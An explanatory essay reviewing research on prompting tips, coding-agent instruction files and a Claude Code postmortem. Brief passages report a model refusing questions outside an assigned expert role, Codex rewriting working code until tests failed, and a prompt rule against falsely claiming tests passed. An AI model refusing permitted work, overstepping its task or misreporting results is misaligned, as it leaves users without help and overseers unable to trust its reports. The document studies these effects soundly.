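Many popular prompting tips advise people to be polite to the model, offer it money, threaten it, call it an expert or tell it to think step by step. These tips don't address sources or uncertainty. The kettle shop's system prompt could easily contain several of them: "You are a world-class expert in kitchen appliances. Think step by step. My job depends on this."

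In 2025, researchers based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested these tips in four short Prompting Science Reports. All four reports used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with a PhD in the right field get about 65% of them right, and skilled non-experts get 34% even with unlimited use of the web. The researchers asked each question 100 times per prompt in the first report and 25 times in the others, so their results depend much less on luck than a single good answer does. But the questions only measure whether a model picks the right option, not whether a tip makes a long answer clearer or adds invented details to it.

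### Politeness and the pass mark

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, tested politeness and formatting on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with four prompts. Three included instructions for formatting the answer. Of these, one introduced the question neutrally, one used "Please answer the following question", and one used "I order you to answer the following question". The fourth prompt left out the formatting instructions.

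Averaged over all the questions, "please" and "I order you" did about equally well. On single questions they could differ enormously. According to the group's summary, *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, "please" did up to 60 percentage points better on some questions and up to 60 points worse on others. These differences cancel because the average effect is

(d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₉₈) ÷ 198

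where each d is the change on one question. A gain of 60 points on one question raises the average by only 0.3 points, and an equal loss on another question brings it back to zero.

Two honest users can reach opposite conclusions about whether saying "please" helps. Suppose it raises the chance of a right answer to one user's question from 20% to 80%, and lowers it from 80% to 20% for the other user's question. If each user asks their question ten times with "please" and ten times without, the first will almost certainly report that politeness helps and the second that it does harm, and both will be right about their own question. More repetitions would only make them more confident. To find out whether politeness is good general advice, they would have to try many different questions.

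The verdict can also depend on how often a model must be right to pass. Meincke and colleagues used three standards for each question, requiring a correct answer in every run, in at least 90% of runs, or in at least 51%. Suppose the shop tests two versions of its prompt on ten customer questions, running each question 100 times. Version A gets each question right in 80 runs. Version B gets seven questions right in every run and the other three wrong in every run.

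| Standard | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs | 80% | 70% |
| Questions right in most runs | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Questions right in every run | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Version A is better for a shop whose customers each ask once, because more of them get the right answer. Version B would suit someone who can identify the seven safe questions and send the other three to a person.

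By the strictest standard, which requires answering the same question correctly 100 times out of 100, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini barely beat random guessing in most of the conditions. That comparison overstates how well guessing would do, since someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never meet this standard. Of these prompt changes, only removing the instruction on how to format the answer had a consistent effect, which was to lower the scores.

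### Offers of money and threats

The third report took up some well-known claims. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". IntuitionLabs' *Why LLMs Perform Better With High-Stakes Emotional Prompts* traces another popular line, "This is very important to my career", to a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, which reported gains from adding emotional sentences to prompts.

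The advice to offer a tip spread partly through social media. Finxter's *Are LLMs Greedy?* describes a test inspired by a Twitter post. On one coding prompt, the quality of GPT-4 Turbo's answer fell by 27% with an offer of ten cents and rose by 57% with an offer of a million dollars. Finxter rightly calls for further tests with other prompts and known right answers, because one prompt isn't enough to tell whether the money made the difference.

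Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, ran a much larger test on five models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used the 198 science questions and 100 engineering questions from another test, MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question. Besides a baseline with nothing added, there were eight additions:

- a tip of a thousand dollars, or of a trillion
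- a threat to punch the model, to report it to HR, or to kick a puppy
- the line about the user's career
- an email warning that the model would be shut down unless it got every trial right
- a story in which the model needs money for its mother's cancer treatment and can earn a billion dollars

On the science questions, only five of the 40 comparisons with the baseline were statistically significant, and the effects were small. At the usual 5% level, about two would be significant by chance alone. On the engineering questions, ten comparisons were significant, including sharp drops for both Gemini models when the prompt included the email, because they responded to the email instead of answering the question.

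The cancer story raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the engineering questions by almost ten points. Meincke and colleagues attribute this to a quirk of that model, since no other model showed a similar gain. Besides offering a billion dollars, the story calls the model an expert and mentions a predecessor who was killed for not checking their work. An ablation that removed these elements one at a time would show whether the reward contributed to the gain.

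Scores on individual questions again varied widely, rising by up to 36 points and falling by up to 35. These changes are weaker evidence than those in the first report. If each comes from 25 runs per prompt on one model, chance could produce a few gaps that large among so many questions.

So Brin's claim fails as general advice for these five models on difficult exam questions. The test didn't measure other effects people may want from a threat or a tip, such as longer code or a more thorough search.

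### Expert roles and accuracy

Role prompts have more official support than threats. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), the fourth report, quotes three vendors' guides. Google's Vertex AI guide recommends assigning a role, Anthropic's documentation has a template that begins "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI's developer materials suggest "You are a world-class Python developer".

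Basil and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared a baseline with eight expert roles, from physics to history, and three ignorant ones: a layperson, a young child and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese. The models answered the science questions and 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry.

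On the science questions, no expert role reliably beat the baseline for any model, even when the role matched the subject. On the MMLU-Pro questions, expert roles significantly improved only one of the six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose score rose by 8.9 points with the engineering expert role. The only role that significantly improved its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a young child who sometimes mixes things up, which raised the model's score on the science questions by 9.8 points.

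The ignorant roles lowered scores more often, and all three did so for o4-mini on the science questions. The models were evidently responding to their roles, which makes the lack of benefit from the expert roles more informative. A role can make a model answer worse, but a job title doesn't give it facts it lacks.

An expert role can also make a model refuse. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of about 10.6 of 25 runs per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. If the kettle shop gives its assistant the role of an expert in kitchen appliances, the assistant may decline to answer a question about the right to return a purchase.

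One weakness of the comparison is that the system prompt described the model as "a very intelligent assistant" in every condition, including the baseline. The study therefore measured what an expert role adds to that description. A prompt with no role at all might have done worse than the baseline.

An earlier study, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023), did compare roles with no role. It tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions with four families of open models. The roles were 112 occupations, such as lawyer and software engineer, and 50 relationships, such as mother and friend. No role did significantly better than the question alone, and some did worse. David Jurgens, one of the researchers, told The Markup (2024) that matching the role to the question's field didn't help. The researchers had expected "engineers" to be better at engineering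 questions.

Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy rose significantly when the best role was picked for each question. But picking it required knowing the right answers, and with 162 roles to choose from, some role will be right on most questions by luck. When the researchers tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than picking one at random. Politeness has the same problem, because some prompts really do better on some questions, but nobody knows beforehand which ones.

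Some evidence favours expert roles. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that they often helped or made no difference and only occasionally did harm. It also found that irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, often made answers worse, even in the largest models. *mimeo* (2026), which reviews this literature, mentions early work in which GPT-4 preferred answers that a model had written as a "distinguished expert". But a preference test may favour answers that sound more expert even when they are no more accurate.

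### Roles for tone and format

The best defence of the vendors' guides is that roles have uses other than improving accuracy. Lennart Meincke, who worked on all four reports, told Knowledge at Wharton that roles hardly matter for factual work but are "still immensely useful" because they produce very different responses. A children's museum and a law firm may want the same fact worded differently, and a role is a short way to ask for that.

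Several studies from 2026 support this view, but they also found drawbacks. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Expert depth | Clarity | Average of six grades |
|---|---|---|---|
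| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Role chosen to fit the question | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The roles made the answers deeper but less clear, and the average alone showed no apparent effect. The carefully chosen roles helped most with requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology. Plain prompts did better on questions that asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation.

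*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 71.6% to 68.0%. Longer descriptions of the expert lowered it further, to 66.3%. But roles improved format and tone. One model wrote a vague email requesting feedback on a financial report when it had no role, but added a subject line and listed the points it wanted feedback on when it was given one.

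*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) is the most recent test and also covers the newest models. The researchers searched logs of real conversations for requests in which users gave the model a role. They made a second version of each request without the role and had eight models respond to both. They added rules to each pair that a program can check, such as using no commas, writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a set phrase. The next table shows the change the role produced in four of the models, in percentage points of each scale.

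| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable result | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |

All eight models followed the rules less often when the prompt gave them a role. The drop was just as large after Ji and colleagues adjusted for length, so longer answers don't explain it. This is the most reliable result in the study because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. A language model graded the other two qualities, and its grades agreed well with those of three people.

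These results don't necessarily contradict Hu and colleagues' finding that roles improved format. They had a model grade the format's general quality, and an answer can have neat headings and still break a rule about its length. For the kettle shop, the effect on rule-following matters more than the effect on tone. If its prompt says "Reply in at most three sentences" or "Never promise a refund", an added role might make the assistant less likely to comply. Ji and colleagues tested only simple rules about form, so the shop would have to test the refund rule itself.

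The roles also led some models to add more unsupported specific details. With a role, Qwen3.5-397B produced 321 such failures, about 7% of all its responses. Most were statistics or names of people and institutions. The effect was small and came with the extra detail that roles encourage, and nobody checked whether the unsupported details were false. Even so, an organisation that adds an expert role to prevent hallucinations may get a few more of them.

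### How "think step by step" began

Unlike threats and offers of tips, the advice to have a model reason in steps started with a large measured gain. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models eight solved problems before each new one, either with only the answers or with the steps leading to them as well. Including the steps more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, the collection of school maths problems later used to find the "deep breath" instruction.

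One of the problems concerned a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when it didn't write out its steps. When it did, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly. Writing out the steps helps because each token depends on all the text before it, so a model that has written "3" can use that result in the next step instead of doing the whole calculation before it answers.

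Wei and colleagues tested this explanation with several variants of the prompt. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before the answer, which gave it as many tokens to work with but no steps. In another, it wrote the steps after the answer. Both did about as well as the prompt without steps. The benefit therefore came from writing useful intermediate results before the answer.

From the start, the gain appeared only in models with around 100 billion or more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did without steps. There was little or no gain on the easiest problems, which take a single step.

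Wei and colleagues relied on worked examples. Another 2022 paper, by Kojima and colleagues, introduced the much shorter instruction "Let's think step by step", which also had a large effect on some models, including PaLM 2-L in the "deep breath" study. But *To CoT or not to CoT?* analysed more than 100 papers, ran its own tests on 14 models, and found large benefits mainly for maths and logic. On MMLU, reasoning in steps made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. The kettle shop's assistant might need steps to work out when a guarantee expires, but not to look up how long it lasts.

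### How the benefit shrank

Companies then built the technique into their models. Many ordinary chat models now write out some steps without being asked. Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, to produce a long stretch of reasoning, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. These models already think step by step without being told to.

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), the second Wharton report, measured how much of the benefit was left. It tested five ordinary models and three reasoning models on the 198 science questions. One prompt included "Think step by step", one told the model to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, and one added no instruction.

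The step-by-step instruction raised the ordinary models' average scores by between 4.4% (GPT-4o-mini, not significant) and 13.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) compared with the instruction to answer directly. But it made some models less consistent. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score rose, while the share of questions it got right in all 25 runs fell by 17.2%, because the instruction helped it with hard questions but introduced occasional mistakes on easy ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on both measures.

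These gains overstate how much the tip helps most users, because few people tell a model not to explain its answer. Many of the models reasoned in steps without being told to, and Meincke and colleagues report that asking those models to do so had little effect.

The reasoning models gained even less. The instruction raised o3-mini's average score by 2.9% and o4-mini's by 3.1%, and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3%. Answers took 20% to 80% longer, typically an extra 10 to 20 seconds. The delay may be worth it for a single difficult problem, but in an assistant that serves thousands of customers, it would affect all of them.

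A small replication in a personal blog post, *chain-of-thought in large language models*, found much the same on GSM8K itself. Versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored between 93% and 96% on GSM8K and a common-sense test, with or without worked steps. No prompt could have improved scores that high by much.

Wei and colleagues' result still holds for the models they tested, but the advice that grew out of it usually circulates without the names of those models. Someone who adds the line to a prompt for a current reasoning model will see a careful, correct answer and have no reason to suspect that it would have been the same without the line. The extra seconds are easy to overlook, and the redundant instruction causes no error that would prompt anyone to remove it. *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026), a newsletter for practitioners, lists the tip among those that no longer work on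 reasoning models and says that people still bear the downsides of using it.

The instruction to "think step by step" may still help small or old models. Telling an ordinary model to answer without explanation can remove reasoning steps it would otherwise have written. A shop that wants short replies would do better to let the model reason first and show the customer only the conclusion.

### The same tips in forecasting

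A model may have seen the answers to exam questions in training. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts on a task where that was impossible. Four models were asked to estimate the probability of each of 100 events whose outcomes became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. One question was whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of the year.

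They compared 37 additions with a plain request for a forecast and scored the results with the Brier score,

BS = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

where N is the number of forecasts, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, so they had plenty of room to improve. Here are some of the results:

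| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Take a deep breath | −0.005 |
| Act as an expert forecaster | −0.001 |
| Offer of a tip | +0.006 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the last two effects were statistically significant, and both made the forecasts worse. Bayesian reasoning is a formal method for updating a probability as evidence comes in. Prompting for it made the models' forecasts bolder but not more accurate, although it sounds like ideal advice for a forecaster. The forecasts were on average 20 points away from 50%, compared with 13 points for the plain request.

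A simpler analysis, which the researchers had also planned in advance, gave more favorable results for some prompts. Three, including the one about similar events, still looked better than the plain request after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without such a correction, testing 37 useless prompts would produce, on average, about two "significant" results by chance.

The researchers then combined the most promising additions into longer prompts. They also tested prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt writers and from earlier forecasting studies, and included the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. None of the 18 new prompts reliably improved the forecasts, though with the same 100 questions the study could have missed a small benefit. Only one prompt had a significant effect in the main analysis, and it made the forecasts worse by 0.023. That prompt, written by experienced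 human forecasters, told the model to imagine taking a bet, think up two or three related events, and revise its odds for each.

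## Instruction files for coding agents

A coding agent uses a language model to read and edit a project's code, run commands and propose changes. The code is kept in a repository, a folder with a record of every past change. Programmers can save their prompting tips in a context file, a set of standing instructions that the model reads every time it starts work in that repository. The file is usually called AGENTS.md or, for Anthropic's Claude Code, CLAUDE.md.

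The AGENTS.md format's website shows a short sample file that lists the commands to install, start and test a project, followed by a few style rules such as "Single quotes, no semicolons". The site also suggests including a project overview, security considerations and anything else a new teammate would need to know. The kettle shop's web developers might write "Store prices in pence, as whole numbers" and "Run the checkout tests before you finish".

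*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) checked 22,854 popular and active public repositories in October 2026 and found instruction files for coding agents in 26.3% of them. Of those, the median project had 818 words of instructions, and nearly all had at least one rule, most often about code style or how to build the software. Three quarters of the instructions gave no reason, and only 10.8% of the projects cited an incident or other evidence for any of their instructions. A language model classified the instructions and often disagreed with a human about what a rule concerned, so the percentages are approximate.

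Claude Code loads the instruction file at the start of each session and sends it to the model as a user message, right after the system prompt. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) quotes the text introducing the file, which includes "you MUST follow them exactly as written". The model can still ignore a line, and Anthropic's documentation calls the file "context, not enforced configuration". A team that wants the checkout tests to run before every commit can instead use a hook, a command that the software runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides.

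### From a shared format to 60,000 projects

Developers complained in May 2025 that every coding agent wanted its own instruction file. Socket's *AGENTS.md gains traction as an open format for AI coding agents* reported that several tools supported AGENTS.md by July and that more than 20,000 repositories used it. In a December announcement, OpenAI (2025) put the number at more than 60,000 projects and said that the format makes agents' behaviour "far more predictable", but cited no test of this.

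Others gave plausible reasons for using the files. Sawers (2025), in *The rise of Agents.md, an open standard and single source-of-truth*, argued that agents without good instructions guess at build steps and conventions, which slows them down and makes their work unreliable. Anthropic's *Using CLAUDE.md files* (2025) said a well-configured file "transforms how Claude works with your specific project". It recommended including a project summary and a map of the main folders, but gave no measurements. Users could also run the /init command to have Claude examine the code and generate the file. In Zarzycki's census, about one in six projects with instructions had text matching the output of such a command.

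Anthropic's current documentation advises adding a line to the instruction file when Claude "makes the same mistake a second time". Waiting for a repeated mistake is better than reacting to a single error, but the developer still has no comparison of how Claude performs with and without the line.

### The ETH study

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar ran the largest comparison of this kind in 2026. They collected 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written context files. Each task came from a real change to the code, and an agent solved it if its version passed tests for the required behaviour. The agents attempted every task with no context file, with a model-generated one, and with the developers' own. The researchers also used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established benchmark built from bug reports in popular Python projects. Those projects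 had no context files, so the researchers compared only a generated file with none.

The study covered three coding tools and four models. The table shows how many of the 138 tasks each combination solved.

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
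| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by 2 points on these tasks (p = 0.37) and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the files had no effect. All three p-values are well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

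The effect on cost was much clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the other tasks, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%. These increases were statistically significant.

The paper's abstract first said that context files tend to reduce success. The current version says that they do not "generally improve" it, which fits the p-values better. In October 2026, *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) still repeated the original claim, reporting that the files "generally reduced task success rates". Like the tips in earlier sections, the warning against context files lost its qualifications as it spread.

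### Why obedience didn't help

The ETH researchers found that agents did follow the context files, so ignored instructions don't explain the missing benefit. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. Agents with context files also ran more tests and searched and read more of the code. A developer who saw an agent follow a file this closely could easily conclude that the file worked.

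The extra activity cost money without solving significantly more tasks. The most direct evidence comes from an ablation that removed the testing section from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. On the 138 tasks, the average cost fell from 47 to 37 cents, while the success rate went from 68.1% to 66.7%, a difference of two tasks that could easily be chance. On SWE-bench Lite, removing the section also saved money, and the success rate rose slightly.

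Overviews of the code, which should help an agent find the right place to work, were no more useful. Three of the four models included one in nearly all the context files they generated, but agents with context files took about as many steps to reach the first relevant file as agents without them. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly more. It sometimes searched for the context file and read it repeatedly, although the file's text was already in the prompt.

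The generated files probably repeated what agents could learn from the project's other documents. When the researchers deleted all other documentation, the generated files raised success by 2.7% on average. A context file may therefore be more useful in a project with no other documentation, which could explain some developers' enthusiastic reports.

*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did find a large improvement: rules raised success by 13.8 points on a selected part of SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the same kind of test. But random rules helped as much as expert-chosen ones, and when the researchers tested rules individually, only prohibitions helped. A team that compared its carefully written file with no file would see a real gain and credit its own advice. To find out whether the content mattered, it would also have to try a file of unrelated rules.

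### A smaller test with two agents

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three Python repositories. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, three times under each of three conditions, for 288 runs with valid results. The agent got either no context file, the whole file in its prompt, or a hint that it could consult a set of reference pages. For two of the repositories, these pages contained far more text than the context file.

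| Context | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (24 of 45) | 58.8% (30 of 51) |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 56.9% (29 of 51) |
| Pages to consult | 55.6% (25 of 45) | 52.9% (27 of 51) |

Supplying the whole file changed the total by one run for each agent, in opposite directions. Most tasks couldn't show an effect because the agent either always solved them or always failed. By Khatri's own simulation, a study with 17 tasks and three repeats would miss even a 30-point effect 43% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks. (How to choose that number is left to the section on testing an instruction.)

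Khatri's examination of the runs that almost passed is more useful than the totals. One task required the agent to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. Nothing in the project's context file would have corrected this wrong choice of design. Khatri concludes that agents failed because they lacked skill in writing the code, not facts about the project, but leaves open whether a file written for a particular task could help.

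Khatri also tries to explain why earlier studies disagreed. A task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or impossible for another, so studies of different agents could find different effects. In Khatri's data, six of the 15 shared tasks were borderline for only one of the two agents. But Khatri describes the ETH study as a test of Claude-family agents, when two of its four combinations used Codex and one used Qwen Code. The study Khatri contrasts it with also used Codex, so a difference between agent families can't account for much of the disagreement.

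### Time and tokens saved

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), that earlier study, instead measured how quickly an agent finishes. It used 124 small changes from 10 repositories, and each change covered at most 100 lines in at most five files. Codex, using GPT-5.2-Codex, had to reproduce each change once with the project's AGENTS.md and once without it.

| Median per task | Without file | With file | Change |
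|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 98.6 seconds | 70.3 seconds | −28.6% |
| Output tokens | 2,925 | 2,440 | −16.6% |
| All tokens | 223,707 | 226,582 | +1.3% |

The savings in time and output tokens (the text the model writes) were statistically significant. But output is only about 1% of all tokens, and most of the rest is text the agent reads. The median total token count rose slightly, while the mean fell by about 10% because the file saved the most on a few very long runs.

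Lulla and colleagues didn't measure whether the agent's changes were correct. They inspected 50 tasks by hand to check that the agent had made a genuine attempt. This inspection would catch an empty answer but could miss a subtle bug. An agent can also finish sooner because it checks less, so the study doesn't contradict the ETH finding on success.

The two studies do conflict on effort, since the ETH agents took more steps and cost more. Khatri suggests that Lulla and colleagues' result reflects the mechanics of adding text to the prompt, but a longer prompt wouldn't by itself make the agent write less. The choice of projects may matter more, since Lulla and colleagues kept only repositories whose files covered conventions, structure and a project description, and used only small changes. A good description may save exploration on a small job, while on a larger one the agent may spend more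 time following the file's instructions, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Khatri's data include one example of how a context file can save time. The file for opshin, a compiler, warns that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the average attempt fell from 45 minutes to 34. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks, wasn't planned in advance and isn't statistically significant. But the warning could plausibly have helped, because an agent can't easily tell how slow the tests are until it has run them.

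### What a null result leaves open

People often misread a null result, meaning one with no significant difference, as proof that there is no effect. For the ETH result on developers' files, working back from the p-value with a standard approximation gives a 95% range from about one point worse to six points better. A gain of 20 points is therefore very unlikely, and claims that these files transform an agent's success rate look exaggerated for projects of this kind. But the data are consistent with both a useful gain of four points and no gain at all.

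Whether such a gain matters depends on what it costs. Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 tasks at 40 cents each, and a context file adds 19%, or $76 in total. If the file truly raises the success rate by 2.4 points, the shop gets 24 more solved tasks for about $3 each, which is much cheaper than a programmer's time. If it truly lowers the rate by one point, the shop spends the $76 and solves ten fewer tasks. A team that waits for p < 0.05 before using any file could miss the 24 extra tasks, while a team that adopts a file because it sees "no significant harm" could be paying for worse results.

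An average can also hide differences between agents. Qwen3-30B-Coder, the weakest model in the ETH study, solved 11 more tasks with the developers' files, and Sonnet 4.5 solved four fewer. Weaker models may benefit more, but each success rate has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. A team that uses one agent on one project would learn more from its own tasks than from the average. The ETH tasks were also all in Python, which models handle well, and agents may need more help with a less common language.

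Counting passed tests also limits what the result can show. Suppose the shop's context file says to record errors through a central log. An agent that prints them to the screen instead may still produce a working checkout page and pass every test. By that measure, the line about the log would appear useless, even though the shop's programmers would have to correct the code by hand. The ETH researchers accept that context files are useful for specifying unusual practices like this one, and recommend limiting the files to specific instructions that the code doesn't already make clear.

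Anthropic now partly agrees in its documentation. Its /doctor command proposes cutting folder layouts and architecture overviews from a project's CLAUDE.md and keeping pitfalls, reasons and unusual conventions. In November 2025, the company had recommended including a folder map. The change is sensible, though the documentation also lists "project layout" as something to include. Anthropic also advises keeping each file under 200 lines, saying that agents follow longer files less reliably. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that no controlled comparison supported existing advice about length. In the ETH study, length had no clear relation to success or cost.

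### When the file is out of date

Unusual conventions are worth writing down, but if a convention changes and the file isn't updated, an agent that follows the file will use the wrong one. Xu and Wu tested this with 40 small Python projects in which the context file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. They asked Claude Code (with Sonnet 5.5) and Codex (with GPT-6 Sol) to add a feature to each project. In 90.1% of the choices between the two conventions, the agents followed the file.

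Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex rarely mentioned it. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. Xu and Wu attribute this to the agents receiving the context file as an instruction but the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent.

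They then tried to fix the problem with another prompt instruction. They added a sentence to the user's personal context file instructing the agent to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, Codex stopped rewriting working code, and the tests passed in all 160 runs, up from 89.4%. Few prompt instructions have evidence this good, from a paired comparison that measured both whether the agent obeyed and whether it did damage.

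Even so, the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. Suppose the shop has decided to store prices in pence and updated its context file, but most of its code still uses pounds with decimals. An agent following the same sentence would then keep writing prices the old way. Before adding the sentence, the shop would need to try it on projects where the file is right and the code is out of date.

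## When company tests missed a fault: Claude Code and GPT-4o

A company can test an instruction before release and still miss its harmful effects. In April 2026, after several weeks of testing, Anthropic added an instruction limiting the length of Claude Code's messages. It withdrew the instruction four days later because the agent had become worse at programming. The fullest account is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem (a company's report on its own failure) dated 23 April.

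### The length limit

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic was about to release, wrote more than its predecessor. This made it better at hard problems but used more tokens. A coding agent writes short messages between tool calls, for instance to say what it found in a file, and a final message when it finishes. The new line in the system prompt told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". Final messages could be up to 100 words, or longer if the task required it.

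Anthropic found no drop in performance in the evaluations it ran, and released the limit with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. By then it was already investigating weeks of complaints about Claude Code. During that investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time to measure their effect, using a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April. The company had tested the instruction before release, but those evaluations didn't cover what the instruction damaged.

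Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation that showed the drop or say how many tasks it had. A drop of this size is hard to measure. Suppose an agent solves 70% of 500 tasks with one prompt and 67% with another. If the two sets of runs are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 31% of the time. Anthropic was also checking many lines on several evaluations, which made a chance drop more likely to appear somewhere. But both models scored lower, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and removing the line had little downside, so the company's decision was reasonable even if the 3% is uncertain.

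The postmortem doesn't explain how a limit on messages could make code worse. Perhaps the model used the text between tool calls to reason through the task, as the models in Wei and colleagues' experiments did when they wrote out their steps.

Anthropic's employees may have been poorly placed to notice the damage, because they used a different prompt. The blog post *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026) examines Claude Code's source code, which the company had accidentally published. By the start of April, the employees' version had both word limits, while the public version only told the model to be "extra concise". But the employees' version also told the model never to claim that tests had passed when they hadn't, and had a second agent try to break any substantial change. These safeguards might have offset some of the harm. Anthropic does say that the limit hurt coding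 quality "in combination with other prompt changes".

### Two faults that weren't prompt instructions

The postmortem covers two other faults, which overlapped with each other but ended before the length limit began.

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Claude became forgetful and repeated itself |
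| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Coding quality fell |

Anthropic's tests had shown that lower effort slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter, and the company wrongly judged that users would accept this. A programming error caused the deleted reasoning. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept clearing it at every later turn. The error got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing it, partly because an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions.

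### What the complaints could show

Most of the complaints came before the length limit existed, so they can't have been about it. But they prompted Anthropic to search the whole product for faults, and that search led it to the limit.

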